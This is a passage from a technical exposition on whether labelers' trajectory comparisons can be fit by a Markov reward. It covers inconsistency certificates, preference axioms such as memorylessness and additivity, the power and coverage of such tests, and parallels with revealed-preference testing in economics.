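The simplest violation is a strict preference between two trajectories with identical count vectors. Their difference vector is zero, so this comparison alone is a certificate of inconsistency. Suppose a kitchen robot can wash its gripper before or after cooking, and the state records only that the robot is in the kitchen. Without discounting, both orders give the same counts, so no Markov reward can represent a labeler's strict preference for washing first.

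With a discount factor below 1 this answer is no longer a violation, because a labeler who values washing more than cooking would want the washing to come first. One more answer can rule out that explanation. Suppose the labeler also prefers cooking twice to washing twice. If $x$ is the reward for washing minus the reward for cooking, the two answers require

$$(1-\gamma)\,x > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad -(1+\gamma)\,x > 0.$$

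No $x$ satisfies both for any $\gamma$ from 0 to 1. The weights $1+\gamma$ and $1-\gamma$ form a certificate.

A violation can also arise across *matched comparisons*, which pose the same choice of later steps after different earlier steps. The container example is one such case. The earlier steps cancel out of each difference vector, so if the labeler reverses the choice, the two vectors point in opposite directions. This holds even if one comparison's earlier part is a step longer. Its difference vector is then smaller by a factor of $\gamma$, so the two vectors sum to zero when the shorter comparison's vector is weighted by $\gamma$ and the longer one's by 1.

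De Finetti's rule is a matching test of this sort, extended to steps shared anywhere in the trajectory. The five-room answers belong to a complete ranking of all 32 trajectories that obeys the rule, so searching that ranking for reversed choices would turn up none. Checking matched comparisons is useful, but it can't replace the linear program.

The third kind is a *cycle*. Suppose a labeler prefers RR to BB, BB to RB, and RB to RR. Each trajectory is preferred once and rejected once, so the difference vectors, each with weight 1, sum to zero. The shortest cycle has two comparisons, and a labeler produces one by answering the same question differently on two occasions. A cycle may include ties as long as at least one preference is strict.

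### Cycles and history dependence

The contradiction in a cycle has nothing to do with the steps inside the trajectories. If $U$ is any trajectory utility, the three answers above require

$$U(RR) > U(BB) > U(RB) > U(RR),$$

which is impossible. A history-dependent reward also gives each trajectory a single return, so it fails for the same reason. Giving the reward a memory doesn't help with a cycle, whose likelier causes include mistakes, changes of mind and pooled answers from people who disagree.

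If the data contain no cycle, on the other hand, some history-dependent reward always fits. First treat tied trajectories as one item. Without cycles, it is possible to list the items so that every winner comes before the trajectories it beat. Numbering the list from the bottom up gives a trajectory utility $U$ that agrees with every answer. To turn it into a reward, pay at each step the change in $U$ that the step brings about:

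$$R_t = \frac{U(\text{trajectory through step } t) - U(\text{trajectory before step } t)}{\gamma^t}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is positive, and $U$ is zero for the empty trajectory and for any partial trajectory that nobody judged. In the sum of discounted rewards, every term cancels except the utility of the whole trajectory. The reward at step $t$ may depend on everything up to that point, which includes all the information the formula needs.

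A perfect fit to the comparisons is therefore weak evidence for an unrestricted history-dependent reward. If 100 comparisons involve 200 different trajectories, no cycle is possible, and such a reward can fit any set of answers, even ones chosen by coin toss. The reward from the formula is effectively a lookup table and predicts nothing about new trajectories.

Comparisons can thus favor a history-dependent reward over a Markov one only through cancellation failures that are not cycles. The kitchen, container and five-room examples are all failures of this kind, though the first kitchen answer alone counts only against undiscounted rewards. A certificate is easy to check if every comparison in it is necessary. It then either is a cycle or contains none, because a cycle inside it would already be a smaller certificate. Solvers based on the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear programs,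 can return certificates without unnecessary comparisons. Other solvers may return certificates that mix several contradictions, and the analyst then has to remove comparisons one at a time until every remaining one is necessary.

A dataset can contain both a cycle and another kind of failure, and the two can share a comparison. Suppose the matching labeler prefers RR to RB and BB to BR, but prefers RB to RR when asked the first question again. The two answers to the repeated question form a cycle. If the labeler meant the first answer, the matched violation remains and only a history-dependent reward fits. If the labeler meant the second, a Markov reward that scores the blue lid above the red one fits both remaining answers. The linear program can't determine which answer was the mistake.

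## Axioms on preferences that guarantee a Markov reward

A certificate of inconsistency shows that no Markov reward fits one particular set of answers. Other research assumes a person who has a preference between any two options, including gambles, and looks for *axioms*, general rules that hold exactly when those preferences come from a reward. The axioms help interpret a failed linear program because they separate the ways preferences can fail to be Markov. Some are easy to check on ordinary comparisons, but others concern gambles that labelers never see.

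### Lotteries over trajectories

A *lottery* is a random draw from several trajectories with known probabilities. For example, ½RR + ½BB is a coin toss between the two matching trajectories. Preferences between lotteries show strength of preference, which a plain ranking of trajectories does not. As Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022), someone who ranks *x* above *y* and *y* above *z* has not revealed whether they prefer *y* to a coin toss between *x* and *z*.

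In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave four axioms for a person's preferences over lotteries. $L \succsim M$ means the person likes $L$ at least as much as $M$, and $L \sim M$ means the person likes them equally.

- *Completeness*: for any two lotteries, $L \succsim M$ or $M \succsim L$.
- *Transitivity*: if $L \succsim M$ and $M \succsim N$, then $L \succsim N$.
- *Independence*: for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $L \succsim M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succsim pM + (1-p)N$.
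- *Continuity*: if $L \succsim M \succsim N$, then $pL + (1-p)N \sim M$ for some $p$ from 0 to 1.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a trajectory utility $u$ such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Another utility represents the same preferences if and only if it has the form $a\,u + b$ with $a > 0$.

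The matching labeler can satisfy all four axioms, with a utility of 1 for RR and BB and 0 for RB and BR. The axioms therefore don't guarantee a Markov reward. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* notes that they guarantee only a history-dependent one. A Markov reward requires a further axiom that connects preferences at different moments.

### Plans that stay preferred

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, works with *prospects*. A prospect is a state together with a plan for everything the agent will do from there on. Pitis assumes *Markov preference*, meaning that a person's preference between two prospects doesn't depend on the time or on what happened earlier. The main added axiom is *dynamic consistency*. Write $a\Pi$ for taking action $a$ and then following plan $\Pi$, and $T(s,a)$ for the random next state. Then

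$$(s, a\Pi) \succ (s, a\Omega) \quad\text{exactly when}\quad (T(s,a), \Pi) \succ (T(s,a), \Omega).$$

In other words, the person ranks two plans for tomorrow the same way today as they will when tomorrow comes. Two more axioms cover special cases. Under the first, plans that differ only in situations that never arise are equally good. Under the second, as the person follows one plan for longer before switching to another, the utility approaches that of never switching.

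The matching labeler prefers RR to RB, so dynamic consistency requires a preference for the red lid in room two. The labeler also prefers BB to BR, which requires a preference for the blue lid there. Under Markov preference, only one of these lid preferences can hold. Pitis resolves this by redefining the states, merging two histories only if they end in the same state and lead to the same ranking of all plans. For the matching labeler, this adds the container's color to the state in room two.

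Even with all seven axioms, Pitis does not arrive at an ordinary discounted reward. The utility satisfies

$$U(s, a\Pi) = R(s,a) + \Gamma(s,a)\,\mathbb{E}\big[U(s', \Pi)\big],$$

where the factor $\Gamma$ is positive but may differ from step to step. It may even exceed 1, as long as the distant future eventually fades. Pitis illustrates this with an agent that walks forever along a cliff on a low, middle or high path, and may jump down but never climb up. The three paths have utilities of 100, 0 and 50, and four routes with jumps have utilities of their own. These satisfy all the axioms, but no reward on three states with a fixed discount factor reproduces them. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the high path and the routes with jumps force the low path to be worth −30 and the middle one −20, so even their order comes out wrong.

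### Memorylessness and the reward multiplier

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use lotteries over finite trajectories instead of prospects, which brings the theory closer to comparison data. They add a single axiom, *memorylessness*. For every trajectory $\tau$ that ends in a state $s$, and all lotteries $L$ and $M$ over trajectories that start in $s$,

$$\tau \cdot L \succsim \tau \cdot M \quad\text{exactly when}\quad L \succsim M.$$

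The dot joins the opening $\tau$ to what follows. The matching labeler violates this axiom. If $L$ adds a red lid and $M$ adds a blue one, the labeler prefers $L$ after a red container and $M$ after a blue one, but the axiom requires the same ranking of $L$ and $M$ after every opening.

The proof of what memorylessness guarantees takes a few lines. Let $t$ be a step that leads to state $s'$. By the axiom, putting $t$ in front of every lottery that starts in $s'$ leaves their ranking unchanged. Then $u(L)$ and $u(t \cdot L)$ are both expected-utility functions for the same preferences. Since such functions are unique apart from zero point and unit,

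$$u(t \cdot L) = r(t) + m(t)\,u(L), \qquad m(t) > 0.$$

If the empty trajectory has a utility of zero, $r(t)$ is the utility of the step on its own. The other number, $m(t)$, is a *reward multiplier* that scales everything after the step. For three steps the utility is

$$u(t_1 t_2 t_3) = r(t_1) + m(t_1)\,r(t_2) + m(t_1)\,m(t_2)\,r(t_3).$$

A discounted Markov reward is the special case in which every multiplier equals $\gamma$. Memorylessness can't guarantee this, because it only concerns the choice between continuations of the same opening. Multiplying the utilities of all those continuations by 3 or 0.1 never changes which is best.

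### A labeler who is memoryless but not Markov

Suppose another labeler judges how well the robot has packed a lunch. The red lid seals well and the blue one leaks. The blue container holds half as much food, so a good seal on it matters half as much. It is also easier to carry, which has some value in itself.

| Step | Reward | Multiplier on what follows |
|---|---|---|
| Red container | 0 | 1 |
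| Blue container | 1 | ½ |
| Red lid | 4 | (last step) |
| Blue lid | 0 | (last step) |

The utilities are 4 for RR, 1 + ½·4 = 3 for BR, 1 for BB and 0 for RB. The red lid is better on either container, so the lunch labeler is memoryless. But the labeler also prefers RR to BR and BB to RB. The lid is the same within each pair, so under a Markov reward the first preference requires the red container to score higher than the blue one, and the second requires the reverse. The two difference vectors cancel at every discount factor, so the linear program has no solution.

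A robot can still act optimally for this labeler without memory. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh prove that memoryless preferences have an optimal policy that depends only on the current state, provided that the values of the compared policies exist. After an opening $\tau$, total utility is $u(\tau)$ plus a positive multiple of the utility of what follows, so $\tau$ doesn't affect which continuation is best. In this example, the robot should pick the red container and then the red lid, and it should still add a red lid if it ends up with a blue container. A failed linear program therefore rules out a Markov reward but doesn't show that the agent needs memory.

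### Additivity forces the multiplier to 1

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh's stronger axiom, *additivity*, also restricts strength of preference. Let $L$ and $M$ be lotteries that start in the same state $s$, let $N$ and $K$ be any lotteries, and let $q$ be any probability. Additivity requires that

$$q\,(\sigma \cdot L) + (1-q)\,N \;\succsim\; q\,(\sigma \cdot M) + (1-q)\,K$$

holds either for every opening $\sigma$ that ends in $s$ or for none of them.

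The additivity axiom uses the lotteries $N$ and $K$ to measure how much better $L$ is than $M$, and requires the same result after every opening. It implies memorylessness: if one opening is empty and $N$ equals $K$, independence lets us cancel the shared lottery. The matching labeler violates memorylessness, so it also violates additivity.

The lunch labeler violates it because the red lid adds 4 more utility than the blue lid on a red container but only 2 more on a blue one. Suppose $N$ is RB and $K$ is BR, whose utilities differ by 3. The labeler prefers ½RR + ½RB to ½RB + ½BR because their expected utilities are 2 and 1.5. Replacing the red container with the blue one in the first half of each lottery gives ½BR + ½RB and ½BB + ½BR. Their expected utilities are 1.5 and 2, so the preference reverses.

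Additivity implies memorylessness, so the utility already has the form $r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)$. To find $m(t)$, take a continuation $\tau$ whose utility isn't zero and write $\varnothing$ for the empty trajectory. A coin toss between $\tau$ and $\varnothing$ is equally good in whichever order one lists them:

$$\tfrac12 \tau + \tfrac12 \varnothing \;\sim\; \tfrac12 \varnothing + \tfrac12 \tau.$$

By additivity, this remains true after adding the step $t$ in front of the first half of each side:

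$$\tfrac12 (t \cdot \tau) + \tfrac12 \varnothing \;\sim\; \tfrac12 t + \tfrac12 \tau.$$

The expected utilities of the two sides must be equal, which gives

$$\tfrac12\big(r(t) + m(t)\,u(\tau)\big) = \tfrac12\, r(t) + \tfrac12\, u(\tau).$$

Hence $m(t)\,u(\tau) = u(\tau)$, so $m(t) = 1$. If every continuation of $t$ has zero utility, the multiplier has no effect, so we can set it to 1. The utility of a trajectory is then a plain sum of rewards. Conversely, preferences that come from such a sum satisfy additivity.

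This theorem does not cover discounted rewards. A labeler with a Markov reward and $\gamma = 0.9$ violates additivity, because the openings may have different lengths and a longer opening discounts the difference in return between $L$ and $M$ more heavily.

### Temporal γ-indifference

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* allows for discounting with an axiom called *temporal γ-indifference*. Each step $t$ has a number $\gamma(t)$ from 0 to 1, and for all lotteries $A$ and $B$,

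$$\tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot A) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}B \;\sim\; \tfrac{1}{1+\gamma(t)}(t\cdot B) + \tfrac{\gamma(t)}{1+\gamma(t)}A.$$

Setting the expected utilities equal shows what this requires:

$$u(t\cdot A) - u(t \cdot B) = \gamma(t)\,\big(u(A) - u(B)\big).$$

Putting the step $t$ first multiplies the utility difference between $A$ and $B$ by $\gamma(t)$. When $\gamma(t) = 1$, both weights are ½, and a person facing a coin toss between $A$ and $B$ doesn't care which one the extra step delays. If $B$ is the empty trajectory, the equation becomes $u(t \cdot A) = u(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(A)$, which is again a reward plus the utility of the remaining trajectory times a multiplier. The paper proves that preferences have this form exactly when they satisfy the new axiom and the original four.

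For the matching labeler, no permitted values of $\gamma(t)$ work. Preferring RR to RB requires $u$ to be higher for the red lid than for the blue one, and preferring BB to BR requires the opposite. A value of −1 for the blue container would fit both preferences by reversing the ranking of the lids, but the axiom excludes negative values.

The lunch labeler satisfies the axiom, with a $\gamma$ of 1 for the red container and ½ for the blue one. For the blue container, the weights are ⅔ and ⅓. A ⅔ chance of BR and a ⅓ chance of the blue lid alone has the same expected utility, 2, as a ⅔ chance of BB and a ⅓ chance of the red lid alone. This labeler satisfies all five axioms of the Markov Reward Theorem but still fails the linear program, because the theorem lets the discount vary from step to step while the program uses one discount factor throughout.

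Requiring the same $\gamma$ at every step removes the discrepancy. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) states the axiom in this form, and *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) makes a similar change for objectives with a fixed discount. If $\gamma$ is 1 at every step, the axiom is equivalent to additivity, given the original four axioms. If $\gamma(t)$ can instead be any positive number, the axiom is equivalent to memorylessness. A value of zero means that nothing after that step matters, and Shakerinava and colleagues widen memorylessness to allow such steps.

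Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, present the theorem as a complete bridge between rewards and preferences, but only under certain assumptions about policies. One is that a policy is better if, from some length onwards, the trajectories it produces are always preferable. Comparisons of finite clips don't depend on this assumption, since they involve no policies. Abel and Ho expect other reasonable assumptions to lead to other theorems.

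### What ordinary comparisons can test

Most of the axioms are out of reach of comparisons between individual trajectories.

| Axiom | Can ordinary comparisons violate it? |
|---|---|
| Completeness | No. A missing answer isn't a violation |
| Transitivity | Yes, through a cycle |
| Independence | No. A violation needs answers about lotteries |
| Continuity | No. Even a finite set of answers about lotteries can't violate it |
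| Pitis's axioms on situations that never arise and on switching plans ever later | No. They concern unseen behavior and infinite time |
| Dynamic consistency with Markov preference | Yes, if the environment is deterministic, through a changed opening |
| Memorylessness | Yes, through a changed opening |
| Additivity | In part. It concerns lotteries but has consequences for trajectories |
| Temporal γ-indifference | In part, for the same reason |

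A preference with a safety limit can violate independence. Suppose a person accepts up to a 10% chance of a crash and, within that limit, wants the fastest delivery. This person prefers a slow, safe van to a fast one that crashes 20% of the time. If a coin toss decides whether the chosen van goes out at all, the fast van's chance of a crash drops to 10%, which is acceptable, and the preference reverses. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives a similar worked example for goals with constraints. Asking a labeler to compare only completed deliveries would not reveal the reversal.

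Recorded trajectories also leave out risks that didn't materialize. Pitis notes it is unclear whether people should judge a trajectory by what happened or by what could have happened. If a robot carries a vase along the edge of a table without dropping it, one labeler may approve of the result while another objects to the risk. Prospects avoid this ambiguity, but Pitis concedes there is no obvious way to ask people about them.

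Matched comparisons test memorylessness directly if the openings end in the same state. If changing the opening reverses the labeler's preference or switches it between a tie and a strict preference, the two answers can't both come from memoryless preferences. Such a reversal is stronger evidence than a failed linear program alone, since it also rules out a reward with multipliers, like the lunch labeler's.

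A group can fail this test even if each member would pass it. Suppose two people add up their utilities, one discounting by 0.5 per step and the other by 0.9. Option X is worth 10 to the first person only, and option Y is worth 8 to the second person only, so the group prefers X. If both options are delayed by one step, X is worth 5 and Y is worth 7.2, so the group prefers Y. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) studies this problem.

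For additivity, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive a consequence that involves no lotteries. If $\hat\tau_1 \succsim \tau_1$ and $\hat\tau_2 \succsim \tau_2$, and each second part can follow its first part, then

$$\hat\tau_1 \cdot \hat\tau_2 \;\succsim\; \tau_1 \cdot \tau_2.$$

So if each part of one trajectory is at least as good as the corresponding part of another, the whole trajectory is at least as good too. A researcher can test this by asking labelers to compare the parts on their own and then the joined trajectories. The lunch labeler fails this test. On its own, the blue container is better than the red one, by 1 to 0, and the red lid is as good as itself, so BR should be at least as good as RR, but this labeler prefers RR. With a discounted reward, the consequence still holds if the two opening parts have the same length, so a researcher who uses equal lengths won't mistake discounting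 for a violation. The test also depends on labelers judging a short clip by what happens in it, not by what they expect to come next.

### Why passing these checks is not enough

Preferences that come from a Markov reward always pass the two tests above, provided the opening parts in the second test have equal lengths. However, some preferences pass both tests and still fit no Markov reward. One example is the ranking behind the five-room cleaning example, which has a certificate of four answers. It passes the first test because it contains no reversed choices. It passes the second because replacing the first part of a trajectory with a better one improves the whole, and then replacing the second part with a better one improves it further.

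We can identify the axiom that fails by comparing two lotteries, one that picks each of the four winners with probability ¼ and one that does the same with the four losers. Under both lotteries, rooms 1 and 3 are each cleaned with probability ¼ and rooms 2, 4 and 5 with probability ½, so every Markov reward gives the lotteries the same expected return. But by independence and transitivity, anyone who holds the four preferences must prefer the winners' lottery. So if the labeler satisfies the four original axioms, they must violate additivity, although neither test on trajectories detects the violation.

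Any certificate for strict preferences can be read this way. Once its weights are rescaled to add up to 1, they are the probabilities in two lotteries with the same expected counts, one over winners and one over losers. The linear program finds such a pair from comparisons of individual trajectories, so nobody has to compare gambles. The simpler tests still help explain a failure, since they identify the opening or the part that caused it.

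### Preferences that no single reward represents

Some goals violate continuity. Shakerinava and colleagues consider an outcome so bad that a person would not accept even a tiny chance of it in exchange for any improvement elsewhere. Let $p$ and $q$ be lotteries with no chance of this outcome, with $p$ preferred to $q$. Continuity requires some mixture of $p$ and the terrible outcome to be as good as $q$. No such mixture exists, because any chance of the terrible outcome makes the mixture worse than $q$, and without that chance the mixture is just $p$, which is better than $q$.

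Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, the other three axioms still give a utility, but it is a list of numbers instead of a single number. This utility is called *lexicographic* because the person compares the first numbers and looks at the next only to break a tie, as in alphabetical order. Shakerinava and colleagues extend the result to sequences of steps. With memorylessness, each step has a list of rewards, and a matrix replaces the multiplier. An optimal policy that depends only on the current state still exists under a condition similar to requiring a discount factor below 1. They caution that goals that allow no trade-offs may be uncommon in practice.

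A finite data set can't show that a labeler has preferences of this kind. Suppose a labeler ranks a robot's trips by the number of broken dishes and uses duration only to break ties. If no trip in the data lasts more than 100 steps, a reward of −1 per step and −101 per broken dish reproduces every answer. For any finite set of comparisons, of trajectories or lotteries, a small enough weight on the second criterion never overturns the first, so finite data can't violate continuity.

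In Shakerinava and colleagues' main safety model, however, all trajectories that end in the terrible outcome are equally bad, and comparisons can show this. Suppose a labeler prefers a smooth drive to a rough one of the same length when both end in a parking space, but rates them equally bad when both end in the same crash. Under a Markov reward, a shared ending would add the same amount to both drives' returns, so no Markov reward fits both answers.

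An agent can have an optimal policy even if no reward expresses its goal. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup (2023), in *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies*, prove this for finite trajectories, assuming completeness, transitivity and a weaker form of independence. Under this weaker form, mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery may turn a strict preference between them into a tie but can't reverse it. One of their examples is a person who, once there is any chance of an unacceptable event, cares only about how large that chance is. No reward, even a history-dependent one, can express this person's preferences over lotteries. An ordinary trajectory utility can still express their preferences between individual trajectories, so the usual trajectory comparisons can't reveal the problem.

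Without the weaker condition, there may be no best policy. In another of their examples, a person judging from the start wants the agent to avoid a certain action, but after one particular opening wants the agent to take it, so no policy can satisfy both wishes.

An optimal policy can exist even when preferences contain cycles. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* assigns a margin of preference between any two state-action pairs. These margins can form a cycle, for example when a person compares robots on position, speed and stability and prefers whichever is better on two of the three. The paper defines a policy as optimal if no other policy beats it on average over the long run. It proves that, under standard conditions on the environment, such a policy exists and depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random.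 So a cycle rules out every reward function, but it does not prove that an agent needs memory.

In *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes*, Haskell (2026) starts with preferences that depend on the past and looks for the least an agent must remember. Haskell merges two histories if they end in the same physical state, each common plan is equally good after either history, and both conditions still hold after any common next step. Under further axioms, the merged histories form the smallest set of states that allows utility to be calculated step by step. A single comparison can show that two histories must stay separate, but no finite number of comparisons can prove that they are equivalent under every possible plan.

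## Sparse coverage and tests that cannot fail

Suppose the matching labeler answers only two questions, preferring RR to RB and RR to BR. The linear program finds a Markov reward that fits, with higher rewards for the red container and red lid than for the blue ones. It would have found one for any other answers too, so passing the test gives no information about the labeler. Whether a set of comparisons can fail depends on its *coverage*, meaning which trajectories and pairs it contains and how often labelers judged each pair. This problem arises even if the labeler never makes a mistake, and an analyst can check for it before anyone answers a question.

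### The rank condition

Suppose a labeler compares $n$ distinct pairs of trajectories. Each pair's difference vector, defined before labeling, is the first trajectory's count vector minus the second's. The labeler's answer determines only whether to flip the vector's sign. The *rank* $r$ is the size of the largest linearly independent subset of these vectors, meaning one in which no vector is a weighted sum of the others.

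If $r = n$, then for any list of $n$ numbers, some reward produces exactly those differences in return. Every possible set of answers therefore fits a Markov reward, including answers with ties. No certificate of inconsistency can exist, because a certificate needs difference vectors that cancel, and there are none when $r = n$.

If $r < n$, the vectors satisfy $n - r$ independent linear relations, and every certificate comes from these relations. In the container example, a trajectory's return depends, apart from a constant, on two unknowns: the difference in reward between the red and blue containers, and the difference in reward between the red and blue lids. The rank is therefore at most 2.

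| Pairs asked | $n$ | $r$ | $n-r$ | Sets of strict answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR–RB, RR–BR | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| RR–RB, BR–BB | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| RR–RB, RR–BR, RR–BB | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 8 |
| RR–RB, RB–BB, RR–BB | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 of 8 |
| All six pairs | 6 | 2 | 4 | 8 of 64 |

Whether two questions can detect the matching labeler depends on which two are asked. With the three pairs in the third row, a matching labeler fails the test if its favorite is BB but passes if its favorite is RR.

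A test on the three pairs in the fourth row can fail only if the answers form a cycle, such as RR over RB, RB over BB and BB over RR. Cycles rule out history-dependent rewards too, so this design can't distinguish them from Markov rewards. In general, if the comparisons link $m$ trajectories into $k$ separate groups, cycles account for $n - m + k$ of the independent relations, and only the remaining $m - k - r$ can count against a Markov reward specifically. With all six container pairs, there is $4 - 1 - 2 = 1$ such relation, which is that RR and BB together contain the same steps as RB and BR. Of the 64 possible sets of answers, 40 contain a cycle, 16 fit only a history-dependent reward and 8 fit a Markov reward.

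The rank can also depend on the discount factor. For the kitchen robot that washes its gripper before or after cooking, the rank is 0 without discounting, so a single strict preference between the two orders fails the test. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the rank is 1, and the same preference can't fail. An analyst who tries many discount factors and accepts a pass at any of them needs data that could fail at all of them.

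### Counting the answers that a reward can fit

For larger sets, a formula that the information theorist Thomas Cover published in 1965 gives a first estimate. Suppose the difference vectors have $d$ dimensions and are in *general position*, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. As Cover and Efron state it for systems of linear inequalities, exactly

$$C(n,d) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{n-1}{i}$$

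of the $2^n$ possible sets of strict answers have a solution.

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short derivation, which is easy to restate for rewards. Each comparison splits the space of possible rewards with a plane through the origin, and each region between the planes corresponds to one set of answers that some reward fits. A new comparison adds a plane, which cuts some regions in two and misses the rest. The number of regions it cuts is the number of pieces into which the old planes divide the new one, and the new plane has one dimension fewer than the whole space. Therefore

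$$C(n+1,d) = C(n,d) + C(n,d-1),$$

and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

Dividing by $2^n$ gives the share of answer sets that pass, which equals the probability of at most $d-1$ heads in $n-1$ tosses of a fair coin. The shares for 20 dimensions are as follows.

| Comparisons | Share of random answers that pass |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 21 | All but 2 of about 2.1 million sets |
| 30 | 97% |
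| 40 | 50% |
| 60 | 0.4% |

Answers chosen by coin toss always have a 50% chance of passing when there are twice as many comparisons as dimensions, as Cover (1964) pointed out in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*. A researcher with 30 comparisons and 20 dimensions should therefore expect even random answers to pass.

Difference vectors are rarely in general position, because trajectories share steps and many differences are parallel. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) notes that the assumption usually fails when data points lie on low-dimensional structures. Special positions can only reduce the number of regions, so the formula, with the rank in place of $d$, gives an upper limit on the share that passes. For the six container pairs, the formula gives 12 sets of answers, but only 8 pass.

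A low share can still be misleading if the pairs reuse the same trajectories. *The Number of Linearly Inducible Orderings of Points in d-Space* (Cover, 1967) counts complete rankings instead of separate answers. In its example, an art judge ranks paintings by a weighted average of $d$ numerical attributes. For $n$ paintings in general position, the judge can produce all $n!$ rankings once $d$ is at least $n-1$. By the same argument, every ranking of 21 trajectories fits some Markov reward if their count differences have rank 20. Comparing every pair takes 210 questions, and coin-toss answers would almost certainly fail, but only because they would contain cycles. Anyone with a stable ranking would pass, however much that ranking depended on history.

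(The 1967 theorem needs a slightly stronger condition than the one printed. It gives 12 possible rankings for four points in a plane with no three on a line. The four container trajectories form a rectangle, which meets that condition, but its opposite sides are parallel and only 8 rankings are possible.)

### Simulating labelers

These counts treat every set of answers as equally likely, but a history-dependent labeler doesn't answer at random. The relevant measure is the test's *power*, the probability that it rejects a Markov reward when none fits the labeler's preferences. To estimate power, a researcher fixes the list of pairs, writes down a trajectory utility for a hypothetical history-dependent labeler, works out that labeler's answers and runs the linear program on them. Repeating this for many such labelers gives the share that the test would detect.

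The container example is small enough to do by hand. Besides random answers, it has two ready-made labelers. The matching labeler rates RR and BB equally good. The lunch labeler ranks RR first, then BR, BB and RB. A wider range of labelers comes from utilities of the form

$$u(RR) = c + \ell + w, \quad u(RB) = c, \quad u(BR) = \ell, \quad u(BB) = w,$$

where $c$ is the value of a red container, $\ell$ the value of a red lid and $w$ the value of a match. The last column of the table draws all three independently from the same bell curve centered on zero.

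| Pairs asked | Random answers rejected | Matching labeler | Lunch labeler | Random $c$, $\ell$, $w$ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RR–RB, BR–BB | 50% | Rejected | Passes | 50% |
| RR–BR, RB–BB | 50% | Rejected | Rejected | 50% |
| RR–RB, RR–BR, RR–BB | 25% | Rejected | Passes | 17% |
| All six pairs | 87.5% | Rejected | Rejected | 67% |

The first two designs look equally good against random answering, but only the second detects the lunch labeler, whose preference between containers depends on the lid. Even the design with all six pairs misses a third of the labelers in the last column. For these labelers, the match matters less than either color, so a Markov reward could also produce their ranking of the four trajectories. Power falls quickly as the effect of history shrinks. If $w$ is typically a tenth as large as $\ell$, the first design rejects a Markov reward for only 6% of labelers.

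The result depends on which labelers the researcher imagines, and no formula determines that choice. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020) face a similar choice in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, where they measure how much an economic model rules out by fitting it to made-up behavior. They compare choosing this behavior to choosing the alternatives in a power calculation. Both choices have to be guided by intuition and prior knowledge, so they recommend trying several options. For comparisons of a robot's behavior, reasonable candidates include a labeler who wants a key collected before the treasure, or one who stays annoyed after an early blunder.

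Random answers are an especially poor choice for large data sets. *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (Ellis and Neff, 2026) studies Rademacher complexity, a standard measure of flexibility defined as the best correlation a model can achieve, on average, with random values of +1 and −1. As the sample grows, this measure goes to zero for every model of yes-or-no outcomes that rules out at least one pattern on every large enough set of points. Random data therefore stop distinguishing strict models from lenient ones. For example, a Markov reward and a reward that also remembers the previous step would both fail to fit enough random answers. Ellis and Neff propose drawing the simulated behavior from a set that is meaningful in the application, such as behavior that the more lenient model allows and the stricter one does not.

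### The same problem in economics

Economists encountered this problem when testing whether shoppers behave as if they maximize some utility function. If a shopper buys one basket when another was affordable, the purchase reveals a preference for the first. The test looks for cycles among these preferences. *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests* (Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh, 2013) illustrates that if two budget lines never cross, purchases made under them cannot form a cycle. A household whose income rises every year while prices barely move will therefore pass almost regardless of what it buys.

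Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, proposed simulating shoppers who spend their whole budget but pick a basket at random. The test's power is the share of these shoppers who fail it. Andreoni and colleagues apply the method to two experiments. In one, where people divided money between themselves and a partner, 75% of random choosers failed the test but only 9% of the real participants did. In the other, where people chose between gambles, 91% of random choosers and 44% of real participants failed.

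Random choosers can make a design look better than it is. The budget lines may cross where real people never choose, in which case the test would rarely detect even irrational shoppers. Andreoni and colleagues therefore also build artificial participants by drawing the choice on each budget from a different real person at random. In a small example with two budgets, this gives a power of either 25% or zero, depending on what the real participants chose, while random choosers give about 12% in both cases. The same method works for trajectories if several people judged the same pairs, but mixing answers from people with different tastes can create cycles that are not evidence that the reward depends on history.

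Beatty and Crawford (2011), in *How Demanding Is the Revealed Preference Approach to Demand?*, point out that a pass may be a success for the theory or a sign that almost any behavior would pass. To distinguish the two, they use Reinhard Selten's measure, which is the share of real people who pass minus the share of all possible behavior that would pass. With Bronars's random choosers, the second share is one minus the test's power. A score near zero means that people pass about as often as they would by choosing at random.

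*Statistical inference for measures of predictive success* (Demuynck, 2015) includes an application close to the question of Markov rewards, which tests models of utility on purchases by 671 Spanish households over eight quarters. In the standard model, a household's utility is a discounted sum in which each quarter's term depends only on that quarter's purchases. The figures imply that one household out of 671 passed, and that random purchases almost never would. A model in which past smoking builds up a lasting habit did better, with about 53% of households passing against 38% of random purchases. The least demanding model, which lets a household maximize any utility in each quarter separately, had the highest pass rate at about 92%. But random purchases passed about 90% of the time, so the high pass rate is very weak evidence for that model.

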